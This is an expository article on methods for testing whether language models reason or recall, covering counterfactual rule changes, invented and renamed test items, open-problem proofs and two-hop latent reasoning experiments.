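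The tests covered 14 models from the Phi, Llama and GPT families, including OpenAI's o1-preview. Most scored about 95% on the original GSM8K school problems. Accuracy fell by about 10% for nearly every model when only the numbers changed, and it fell further at level 3. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and probability, accuracy fell by about 20% at level 3 for the best model from each developer.

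Lawrence writes in *A Ladder of Reasoning*, an article for general readers, that the altered problems should be no harder for someone who uses the right method. Xu and colleagues, however, count one more operation in every level 3 problem than in the original, so they compared problems by number of operations. Models did worse on level 3 problems with three operations than on original problems with seven, so the extra operation cannot account for the drop. But counting operations does not measure how hard it is to notice that a late sentence cancels an earlier one.

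Their experiment on code isolates that difficulty better. It uses CRUXEval, a set of short programs whose output a model has to predict. The researchers presented the same kinds of edit in two ways, by changing the program directly and by showing the original program followed by a description of the edit. Models did worst with the described edits. Since both versions lead to the same program, the extra drop in accuracy comes from having to apply the edit.

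Xu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the ordinary worked examples in the prompt with altered ones. Most models did much better only when each example showed an original problem together with its altered version. But those prompts also gave the answer to the original version of the test question, so the models had less to work out.

### What the wrong answers show

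Two models can each score 40% on a variant for different reasons. One may keep using the default rule, while the other applies the new rule but makes mistakes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish them, so a tester should also record the wrong answers.

In the library example with five free days, $1.40 for a book ten days late is ambiguous. The model may have repeated the FAQ entry, or it may have remembered the old rule and calculated with it. Changing the case as well as the rule separates these. For a book 13 days late, with five free days, the possible answers are:

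| Answer | How a model could arrive at it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | (13 − 5) × $0.20 | The model followed the stated rule |
| $2.00 | (13 − 3) × $0.20 | The model calculated, but with the old rule |
| $1.40 | The FAQ answer for ten days | Single-source recall |
| $1.80 | Nine days charged instead of eight | A slip in counting |

The model that answers $2.00 is wrong, but it inferred its answer from a rule. Most default-rule errors that researchers report are of this kind.

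A wrong answer in base 9 can mix the two bases. For 27 + 62, 89 follows base 10 throughout, and 80 comes from using base 9 without carrying. But 90 could come from a model that carried correctly in the right-hand column and then returned to base 10 in the next. A tester who counts only 89 as a default-rule error would miss this mixed case.

The design of a test can rule out some explanations even without a list of errors. Every opening in Wu's chess task was legal on either the ordinary board or the board with swapped pieces, but not both. GPT-4 judged 87.8% of openings correctly on the ordinary board, so if it had ignored the swap and judged just as accurately by the ordinary rules, it would have scored about 12% on the swapped board. It scored 53.6%, so it was not simply applying the ordinary rules, though habit may explain some of its errors.

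*MatheMagic* (2025) measures default-rule errors directly. It gave models examples of altered arithmetic, counted how often their answers matched standard arithmetic, and compared that rate with the rate expected by chance. Even the larger models, such as Qwen 32B, gave the standard answer more often than chance, and weaker models kept doing so after many examples.

Unreadable answers need their own category. When one model in the study was given no examples, the scoring program could not read 64.0% of its answers. With 32 examples, this fell to 22.4%, and the model's rate of standard answers peaked. The examples may not have strengthened its habit of giving the standard answer, since they also made more of its answers readable.

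*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a similar count for six models on "off-by-one" addition. The prompt shows sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asks for 3 + 3. An answer of 7 follows the examples, 6 follows ordinary addition, and anything else follows neither. The models gave fewer ordinary answers as the number of examples grew, as a tester would expect if the examples were gradually overriding a habit.

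### Why accuracy drops

The variant may be harder. Wu and colleagues chose bases close to 10 to keep the difficulty similar, but they acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, as students do when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Wu and colleagues expect, though they did not test it, that people would make more mistakes in an unfamiliar base if they were short of time, but not if they had plenty.

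One way to measure difficulty is to include cases in which the new rule and the old one give the same answer. If the library charged 14 cents a day with no free days, a book ten days late would still cost $1.40, but a book 20 days late would cost $2.80 instead of $3.40. The arithmetic is about equally easy in both cases. A model that gets the ten-day question right but answers $3.40 to the other is using the old rule out of habit. If it makes as many mistakes at ten days as at 20, habit isn't the cause, because the old rule also gives the right answer at ten days. A tester needs many such pairs, since results on any one pair can differ by chance.

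A model can also understand the new rule and still answer from habit. GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9 but failed most of the sums, which require applying the rule at every column. A useful follow-up is to give the model a few worked examples. If they remove most of the errors, as in base 8, the model had the ability but did not use it reliably from the instruction alone.

A model may also give the usual answer because it treats the changed rule as a mistake. One problem in Chen's test defines average speed as time divided by distance and requires the speed of a car that travels 120 km in two hours. The expected answer is "1/60 km/h", but time divided by distance gives hours per kilometre, so the unit is wrong. The model answered 60 km/h. A person might well do the same, assuming that the writer had made a mistake.

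*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a related pattern in models trained to reason at length. They can follow instructions but tend to return to familiar reasoning when an instruction looks unusual. It is hard to tell from the answer alone whether such a model reverted to a habit or interpreted the user as meaning something else.

Testers can reduce this doubt by making the new rule believable. For example, a library might well announce that it now allows five free days, so a model is unlikely to treat that rule as an error. If the rule is stranger, the prompt can say that the change is deliberate and ask the model to restate the rule before answering. If the model restates the new rule correctly and doesn't dispute it, but still answers by the old one, that is better evidence of habit.

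### What a correct answer shows

If a model answers $1.00 when the library allows five free days, and does equally well on other cases and other changes to the rule, it can apply a stated rule. One correct answer is weaker evidence, because the model could recall $1.40 from the FAQ and subtract two days' charges ($1.40 − 2 × $0.20 = $1.00). It would then have used the new rule only to correct an answer it had recalled.

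Wu and colleagues describe similar *shortcuts*, routes to the right answer that skip the intended reasoning. A model asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key could recall the note in the usual key and shift it. In the logic task, where a premise about dogs might become a premise about headphones, a model could change the word back and repeat a conclusion it had memorised. This may partly explain why the logic scores fell so little. The drawing task asked for rotated or upside-down objects, and the researchers told the models not to use commands that rotate a finished picture.

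Another shortcut is to copy the answer from an example in the prompt, which a model can do if the answer already appears there. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* tested for this and found signs that two of its six models relied more on copying than on applying the add-one rule, although it says the question needs closer analysis.

A model that infers the answer to the variant may still recall the answer to the original question. It could calculate the fine when the prompt gives five free days, because it has no stored answer for that case, and still repeat the FAQ entry when the usual rule applies. Success on the variant makes it more plausible that the model also infers the original answer, since it has the necessary skill, but doesn't show that it does so.

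Wu and colleagues found that the kinds of chord GPT-4 placed well on a normally tuned guitar were also the ones it placed better on a retuned guitar, and that longer sums were harder in every base. They conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time, to different degrees. This pattern would appear if GPT-4 used one method for both the usual and the changed rule, but also if it used a separate method for each and both had more trouble with harder questions.

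The model may have seen the changed rule in training. Wu and colleagues did not try to find conditions that were absent from the training data, and pages about programming explain base 16 at length. A model that adds correctly in base 16 may therefore be using patterns it learned from such pages rather than applying the rule. To exclude that, a tester has to invent a rule that no training document contains.

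## Using facts and rules that no training document contains

An *out-of-corpus item* is a rule, fact or case that no training document contains. If a model answers questions about such items correctly more often than it would by guessing, it can't be recalling the answers from a source.

A tester can invent a fact or rule, change the names in a real one, or find one that dates from after the training cut-off. For example, a tester could invent the rule that the map library in Orvane charges 3 tallets a day after four free days, so a map ten days late costs (10 − 4) × 3 = 18 tallets. The tester could also copy a real library's FAQ and change the library's name, or wait for a library to announce new charges. The prompt has to supply the rule unless researchers first train the model on it, as they do in experiments on combining facts learned separately.

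Invented test items can end up in training data once they are online. They can also be less new than they look. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that some supposedly synthetic tests reuse existing texts such as novels.

Renaming can leave the answer unchanged. The renamed library still charges 20 cents a day after three free days, so a model that recalls $1.40 from the FAQ will still be right. A model may also recognise the original from the remaining details, as it could with a renamed Marie Curie if the text still mentions her Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry.

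Testing with facts from after the training cut-off works only if the cut-off is accurate, and a developer's stated date may not cover the later stages of training. Some new facts are also predictable from old ones. If a library has raised its daily charge by a cent every January, a model can predict the latest charge without having seen it announced. Asking the question without supplying the fact or rule is a simple check for all three kinds of item. If the model still beats chance, either the answer has leaked or the model can guess it.

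### One set of facts under two sets of names

SynthWorlds is a renaming experiment that keeps the real version for comparison. Gu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between items. One link runs from the actor Ryan Reynolds to his birthplace, Vancouver, and another from Vancouver to George Vancouver, the man who gave the city its name.
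2. They gave every named person, place and organisation a new name of the same type, and altered the dates. Ryan Reynolds became Derek Veylan. The new names also kept their connections, so Vancouver became Metronis and George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis.
3. A language model wrote articles about the renamed world, much like those in Wikipedia. The researchers then put the real names back to make a second set with the same sentences. Each set has more than 6,000 articles.
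4. They wrote 1,200 pairs of matching questions, each of which requires joining two or more facts. "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" has the answer George Vancouver. The same question about Derek Veylan has the answer Altheon Metronis.

They also set 1,000 pairs of navigation tasks, in which a model must follow links from one article to another in at most 30 steps.

The *knowledge advantage gap* is the model's score in the real world minus its score in the renamed one:

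KA = *P*(real) − *P*(renamed)

For navigation, *P* is the percentage of tasks in which the model reached the target. For questions, it is an F1 score from 0 to 100.

The researchers tested six models. Without articles to consult, the models scored about 20 on the real questions and almost zero on the renamed ones. The near-zero score shows that the new names had removed whatever the models could recall.

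The models then answered with *retrieval*, meaning that a search system looked for relevant articles and added them to the prompt. In one version it searched once, and in another it alternated between searching and reasoning. These are the approximate gaps for two of the models:

| Task and condition | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, no articles | 20 | 20 |
| Questions, one search | 24 | 21 |
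| Questions, searches alternating with reasoning | 15 | 10 |
| Navigation, link names only | 30 | 20 |
| Navigation, link names and article text | 21 | 13 |

Scores rose in both worlds after a single search, but they rose more in the real one. Much of the remaining gap came from the search system, which used GPT-5-mini to index the articles and found the right ones less often in the renamed world. When the researchers gave the models all the necessary articles, mixed with irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. A tester who measured the gap only with retrieval could therefore blame the answering model for the search system's failure.

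In the real-world navigation tasks, models often used facts they had not read along the way. One wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, although no article it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the models could see only link names, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one name it had not read in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 60%. When they could also read the articles, the rates were 35% and 15%.

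The gap measures how much a model gains from stored facts of any kind, so it covers more than recall of a single source. A model that names George Vancouver without consulting an article may have read a page that answers the whole question. It may equally have recalled the actor's birthplace and the origin of the city's name separately, and inferred the answer from them. Both routes add to the gap.

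### Why invented items need a real counterpart

Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on questions about an invented world, with the necessary facts in the prompt. That figure has at least two explanations. The questions may be hard to reason through, or the model may normally lean on background knowledge that the invented world took away. A matching set of real questions helps to separate them:

| Real version | Invented version | Likely explanation |
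|---|---|---|
| 42 | 40 | The questions are hard under any names |
| 80 | 40 | The model depends on stored facts or familiar names |

A high score on invented items is less ambiguous because it shows that the model can do the task without stored answers. But as with a changed rule, the model may still recall its answers to the real questions.

### Invented statutes

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) ran an early test with invented rules in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* They started with real law, asking GPT-3 whether particular sections of the US tax code applied to short stories about taxpayers. With the statute in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 71% at best, where chance was 50%.

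The researchers could not tell how much of this came from earlier knowledge of the code. GPT-3 correctly identified eight of the nine tax sections used in the test when they showed it the text without titles or numbers. But when they asked it for the text of 530 sections from across US federal law by number, it never recited one exactly.

They therefore wrote a program that generates statutes with nonsense words. In one statute, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any "oxideney" or "chastiles", and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or "frestes". They asked GPT-3, "Alexis is a portle. Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" GPT-3 answered yes, but the correct answer is no, because portles come under section 1001(c).

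GPT-3 scored 78% on statutes of this size and between 66% and 77% on larger ones. Rewriting the statutes as numbered sentences made almost no difference overall, so the legal layout did not cause the errors.

In 9,000 runs with nonsense words, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it answered that a provision applied when it did not. The correct answer was no in half the runs, so GPT-3 wrongly answered yes in about half of those. It was almost always right when the correct answer was yes. A strong bias towards answering yes accounts for most of its errors, so its accuracy on the yes cases was poor evidence that it was applying the definitions.

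Two worked examples in the prompt, one answered yes and one answered no, raised accuracy on the simplest statutes to 100% in 1,000 runs. On the largest statutes, accuracy reached 81%. GPT-3 could not have read these statutes before, so it was not recalling the answers. But the worked answers also made the task easier by showing it how to look up the list in the named section and check for the word describing the person, which is about the simplest way of applying a rule.

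These results now matter mainly for their method. OpenExempt, a bankruptcy test that Servantez and colleagues built later, has much harder legal questions, but it uses real statutes, so only its cases are new.

### Puzzles in disguised languages

The invented statutes stated their rules, but in a linguistics olympiad, a competition for school students, the solver has to find the rules first. A typical problem gives some words in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and asks for others. Someone who sees that "kalo" means dog, "kaloti" means dogs and "peso" means house can infer that "pesoti" means houses. A solver who already speaks the language can answer without working out the rule from the examples.

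*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by changing the spelling. If *k* becomes *v*, *a* becomes *u* and so on, "kalo" and "kaloti" might turn into "vure" and "vurena". The plural still adds an ending, so the reasoning is the same, but knowing the original language no longer helps much.

The letter swaps can't be random. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after *e* or *i*, but "-suz" after *o* or *u*. A swap that separated *e* from *i* would hide this pattern and might make the problem unsolvable. Experts therefore wrote separate swapping rules for each of 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They also removed the names of the languages and of the places where people speak them. The test has up to six disguised versions of each problem, for a total of 6,995 items. Only an exact answer counts as correct.

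Khouja and colleagues tested 15 models and model versions. The highest score was about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48, by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. Scores also varied between disguises. When the researchers counted only the version of each question that GPT-5 did worst on, its score fell to 0.29.

To check that the disguise worked, they removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original items correctly and 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it had simply translated an English sentence into Welsh. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a finer version of this check for similar puzzles, which deletes individual examples and records which questions depend on them.

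Lost knowledge does not explain all of the fall from 0.59 to 0.48. The researchers gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised version. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions, probably because the spellings looked strange. On the same six problems, models lost 8.6 points on average, but the models built for reasoning lost only 5.8. Unfamiliar spelling could therefore account for the reasoning models' whole loss on these problems.

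Knowledge of the language seems to matter more for other problems. Across models, scores fell by 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 for the Italian one. Among the harder problems, scores tended to fall more for languages with more speakers, which therefore probably have more training text.

The researchers also obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they were online. When the spelling changed, models' scores fell about as much on these as on the other problems, although the models could not have memorised the answers. Problems from after a training cut-off are thus only partly out-of-corpus, because a model could use what it had learned about a language from many documents to answer a new question. Five problems are too few to measure the effect precisely.

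### Fictional languages described without examples

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described rules for fictional languages in ordinary English and asked models to use them. The prompts contained no sentences in those languages, so the models had no example patterns to copy. The paper challenges the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", whose output depends only on surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together.

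The experiment used rules chosen to make the correct output look unlikely compared with ordinary text. It tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule.

One group of prompts asked for stories of about 20 sentences. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, but still asked for ordinary English. The third contained the same list and described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, in which the model was to write. If models merely echo unusual text in a prompt, the second and third prompts should have had similar effects. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in the stories, after the researchers had removed other text:

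| Model | Ordinary story | List present, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Showing the models the list had a small effect, but telling them to use it had a very large one. The researchers could not reliably distinguish Llama's outputs for the second prompt from its outputs for the third.

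This is good evidence that three of the models followed the instruction. It is weaker evidence of inference, because a model can raise its share of rare pairs just by combining items from the list. The other tasks were more demanding. In one, the models had to add a second verb to each sentence and mark it with the ending "-qw". All of them produced double verbs, and the two verbs were less alike in meaning when the instructions stressed that they should be unrelated.

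Translation was the strictest task because it had an answer key and required models to apply several rules at once, covering words, endings and word order. In the hardest version, the correct answers shared no characters with the prompt, so models could not copy them. Some models still matched the key exactly, although others failed. An exact match is hard to explain unless the model used the stated rules to some extent.

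Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in a few unrelated passages. GPT-4o's training data is not public, so they could not search all of it. Still, with so many unusual rules in combination, a single source for the answers is very unlikely.

The researchers present their results as an existence proof that some models can sometimes follow a new rule from its description alone. That is enough to refute the view they were testing, but it does not establish how often models do so.

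### Proofs of open problems

Open problems that a model has solved are the most extreme case, because no document contained a solution before the model produced one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and results on hundreds of other problems.

The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a colouring puzzle. Each town on a map gets one of several colours, and each road has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find one by trying each colour for one town and following the roads outwards. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard if a colouring may break a few of the rules. With enough colours, it should be NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check) to distinguish a map where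 some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one where no colouring satisfies more than 1%.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the result implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those from a standard method. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The literature already contained the conjecture and many opinions about whether it was true, so a model asked only for a verdict could have repeated one of them. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann called very probable in 1859. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November 2026 to prove a generalised form of it, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Neither proof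 was available for a model to recall.

Sometimes the published verdict was wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture about distances that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. It also describes how AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Relying on recall would have produced the wrong answer to both questions, so the AI can't have recalled even the verdict.

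A long proof combines new steps with established theorems and standard techniques, and a model may recall each of those theorems and techniques from a single paper. Partial results on unique games had been in print for years. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Unique games conjecture* lists a 2018 article about a series of proofs that had brought researchers close to resolving the conjecture.

Aaronson quotes the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Arguments in this area often encode each possible colour as a long string and test the string for errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two familiar codes she named. She also complained that it relied on a lot of earlier work with no explanation of why that work applied, given known impossibility results.

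Her remarks suggest that the model may well have recalled the cited results, but seems to have constructed the code itself. However, she was writing on the night of the release, and an idea that an expert doesn't recognise could still come from an obscure source. The Lean certificate only verifies that the steps are valid, so it can't show where they came from either. To find out, someone would have to trace the proof's main ideas one by one through the literature.

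Dates matter in such a search. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three researchers rushed to publish a related result before OpenAI's announcement. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof, and he and two students posted their 95-page paper on 14 September. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September, so the paper was available first. But Minzer heard about the possible proof before he and his students posted the paper, and OpenAI's result is stronger, so the paper can hardly have been the source of the whole proof.

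### Reconstructing chess games

Success on open problems does not mean that a model can reason its way through any task with clear rules. In *RetroChessBench* (2026), Pricope tested GPT-6 Astra on retrograde chess, in which the solver sees a position and has to work out how the game got there. There were seven tasks that asked for a complete game of an exact length, four that asked for the only possible final moves, and one that asked for both possible last moves. The model made two attempts at each task without tools and two with the ability to run code:

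| Correct final answers | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete game of exact length | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Only possible final moves | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Both possible last moves | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| All tasks | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The model therefore failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 with code. Some failures were close. One task required a game of 45 single moves, and both attempts with code produced a legal game of 47. One of them included an argument that 45 was impossible because a pawn blocked the bishop's path, but in the correct solution the bishop moves through before the pawn gets there.

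Pricope suggests that the cause is a shortage of worked examples. Online archives of these puzzles often give the final moves but not the reasoning, so a model may have learned the rules of chess but had little chance to learn how to apply them backwards. This is plausible, and it fits errors like the one about the pawn, where the model had the piece movements right but lost track of when each square was free.

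The study can't confirm this explanation, though. Pricope did not measure how many worked solutions were in the training data, and he notes that detailed treatments exist. He also did not test equally hard puzzles with plentiful worked solutions for comparison, so the failures could just as well come from the length of the search or the difficulty of proving that no other history is possible.

The 12 tasks are also an unrepresentative sample. Pricope started with 58 and ran the model twice on each without tools. The model failed at least once on 47 of them and solved the other 11 both times. He then chose ten of the final 12 after seeing these results, mostly from tasks the model had failed, and counted those same failed attempts in the published score. The figure of 22 in 24 is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra fails at retrograde chess. The selection also exaggerates the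 benefit of code, because a model that does badly on one attempt will often do better on the next by chance.

The original problems and their solutions are public, so these puzzles are not out-of-corpus items. GPT-6 Astra could have recited the solutions if it had memorised them. Its failures show that a model can't necessarily recall a source just because it is online. Both of its correct answers without tools were on puzzles that Pricope had shortened, and in one he had also moved a rook so that the position no longer matched the published diagram.

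Pricope proposes testing his explanation more directly by giving one copy of a model extra training on final answers alone and another copy the same amount of training on full solutions to the same puzzles. Both copies would then be tested on newly composed puzzles. If only the second copy improved, that would show the model needed worked examples. Pricope acknowledges that this result would not prove the original training data lacked them.

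## Joining facts learned from separate documents

A tester can also rule out recall from a single source by using facts that were in the model's training data but in separate documents. Suppose one web page states that the library in Melford belongs to the Eastvale network, another states that Eastvale libraries charge 20 cents a day for late books, and no page gives the charge for Melford. If a model answers "20 cents" when asked about Melford's charge, it can't have recalled the answer from one document, so it either joined the two facts or guessed.

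This is a *two-hop question* because answering it requires joining two facts through an unstated middle item, called the *bridge entity*. Here the bridge entity is the Eastvale network. The model may recall each fact from a single page and still infer the answer, just as it can remember a library's rule and calculate a fine.

Researchers usually make the model answer these tests immediately, without a chain of thought. If the model first writes "Melford is in the Eastvale network", the bridge entity is in the text, and the model only has to answer an ordinary question about Eastvale, which models can generally do easily. Without written reasoning, the model has to join the facts by latent reasoning, and it is much less clear that models can do this.

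If a model can't join separately learned facts without writing out its steps, a correct answer it gives immediately to a two-hop question probably came from a source that states the answer or from a shortcut. If it can, the same answer is much weaker evidence of either. A model that fails to join facts without writing out its steps may still succeed when it can write them out.

### Removing questions whose two ends appear together

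Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989, when Camilo José Cela won. Evans thinks a model has probably not memorised this answer, but acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure. Web pages about a year often list both its famous births and its Nobel Prizes, so a model trained on such a page might have learned to associate Swift with Cela without using the year.

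SOCRATES, a 2024 test, excludes questions of this kind. Most companies keep their models' training data private, so the test's developers searched 4.8 billion documents as a proxy and dropped every question whose first and last items appeared together in the same document. That left 7,232 test cases, which they ran on 41 models.

The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When the best models knew both facts separately, they joined them about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but about 5% of the time if it was a year. One question that goes through a year is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A single overall score would therefore mostly reflect how many questions of each type the test contained.

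The developers also found that models could have used shortcuts to answer 85% of the questions in an earlier test. The models did not necessarily do so, but a high score on that test does not prove that they joined separate facts.

The filter discards some good questions, because a document can mention both Swift and Cela without connecting them. It can also miss a source, because the model may have trained on a page that is not in the proxy collection or that calls a person by another name.

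### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the search by inventing the facts. Each of their 693 triplets consists of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers taught models the two facts in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each, and then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

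For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning. The researchers kept the two-hop questions for the other 243 triplets out of training and used them as the test. The models had practiced the format in training, so unfamiliarity with it could not explain a failure.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could also measure the probability that Llama and Qwen assigned to each possible answer. On average, the correct city was about as likely as a city taken from another test question, so these models were not just narrowly missing the answer.

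Looking up the facts in the wrong order does not seem to explain the models' failure. A model computes in a series of layers, and if the layers that store Russ's marriage come after those that store Hay's birthplace, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also trained the marriages into earlier layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into later ones, which did not help. Training the model to represent the bridge entity internally did not help either.

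Other arrangements did produce correct answers without written reasoning:

| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among facts about ten other triplets | Above chance |
| One invented, one that the model already knew | About 20%, clearly above chance |

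The success with a shared document is hard to interpret. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ, Hay and Showing appear in one document, the model may learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, without looking up Hay. The document does not state that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, but an answer learned this way is close to recall from a single source.

The last row of the table is much better evidence that a model can join facts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about real properties of the bridge entity, in this case Scala, such as who created it. Llama had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no document could have connected him with Hassan-Virtanen, because she is fictional.

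There were 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had joined every pair of facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 65% of the two-hop questions. It answered 20%, a little under a third of that.

The researchers' claim that shortcuts could not have produced a score above chance may be slightly too strong. In one of their examples, Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is Finland, and the model might have guessed this because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But no such cue links a surname to a programming language.

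Balesni and colleagues warn of two opposite mistakes. Testing only real-world questions may produce a *spurious success*, in which the model has memorised the answer or read both facts in one document. Testing only invented facts may produce a *spurious failure*, because models seem to handle facts learned in brief extra training differently from those they learned originally. If the researchers had stopped after their first experiment, they might have concluded that models can't join facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

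### Why newly taught facts are hard to join

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from having to use the bridge entity in two ways. Training on Russ's marriage teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an answer. To find Hay's birthplace, the model has to start another lookup from "Hay", and the internal form it uses to produce an answer may not work for that. Written reasoning avoids this problem because "Hay" becomes ordinary text in the model's input. But this explanation doesn't make clear why an invented fact should combine more easily with a real fact than with another invented one, and the researchers leave that open.

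In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied the role of the training text by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in text that joined two facts, for instance by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The others, whom the researchers call the held-out group, appeared only in plain biographies, as did their friends and enemies.

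When the training text contained only plain biographies, the models answered about 97% of one-hop questions correctly and almost none of the two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding other text about the first group. With the best one, a version of GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in that group who were absent from its question-answering training. For the held-out group, accuracy never rose above 2%.

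Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the added text. Sentences that gave the birthday and named the friend did not help on their own. Sentences that left the friend unnamed, as the test questions did, raised accuracy to 54%, and a version in a compact database format raised it to 71%. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1% to 2% throughout.

Some of the 76% could be recall, because the added text may have stated some of the two-hop facts that the questions asked about. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts. They conclude that a model can join facts about a person without writing out the steps only if its training included text that joined facts about that person.

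Balesni's result with one real fact is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Llama 3 had seen no text that joined facts about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, yet it could answer some two-hop questions about her. The bridge entity may explain the difference. Scala appears in many documents and many kinds of sentence, so a model is trained many times to use it as a starting point. Hay and the friends of people in the held-out group appeared only in the few kinds of sentence that the researchers wrote. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

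### Inferring a rule that no document states

A model may also have to combine far more than two documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with code names. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but no training example said so.

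A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows it down to two points, and a third rules one of them out. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply pick a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances so that the figures wouldn't exactly match any the model had memorised.

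When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. To check that it was not just naming famous places, they used as a baseline how often it gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. GPT-3.5 consistently scored above this baseline, which a model that always answered "Paris" could not do.

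An experiment with biased coins rules out recall from a single source even more clearly. Each training example showed the results of flipping a named coin, and the model had to learn how often that coin landed heads. It takes at least 122 examples to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the exact figure, but those trained on the 80% coin gave that figure a higher probability. This let the researchers identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

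In another task, the models learned 19 simple functions with nonsense names, such as "rkadzu", from pairs of inputs and outputs. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simpler ones, including unusual ones such as *x* + 883. It was much worse at applying one learned function to the result of another, where it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. Balesni and colleagues found a similar difficulty with two invented facts.

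The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse than it had after training, which suggests that it had inferred the hidden values during training and was not recalling individual examples when it answered. If so, "City 50337 is Paris" is hard to classify as either recall or inference, because the model may retrieve it as readily as any other stored fact even though no training document stated it.

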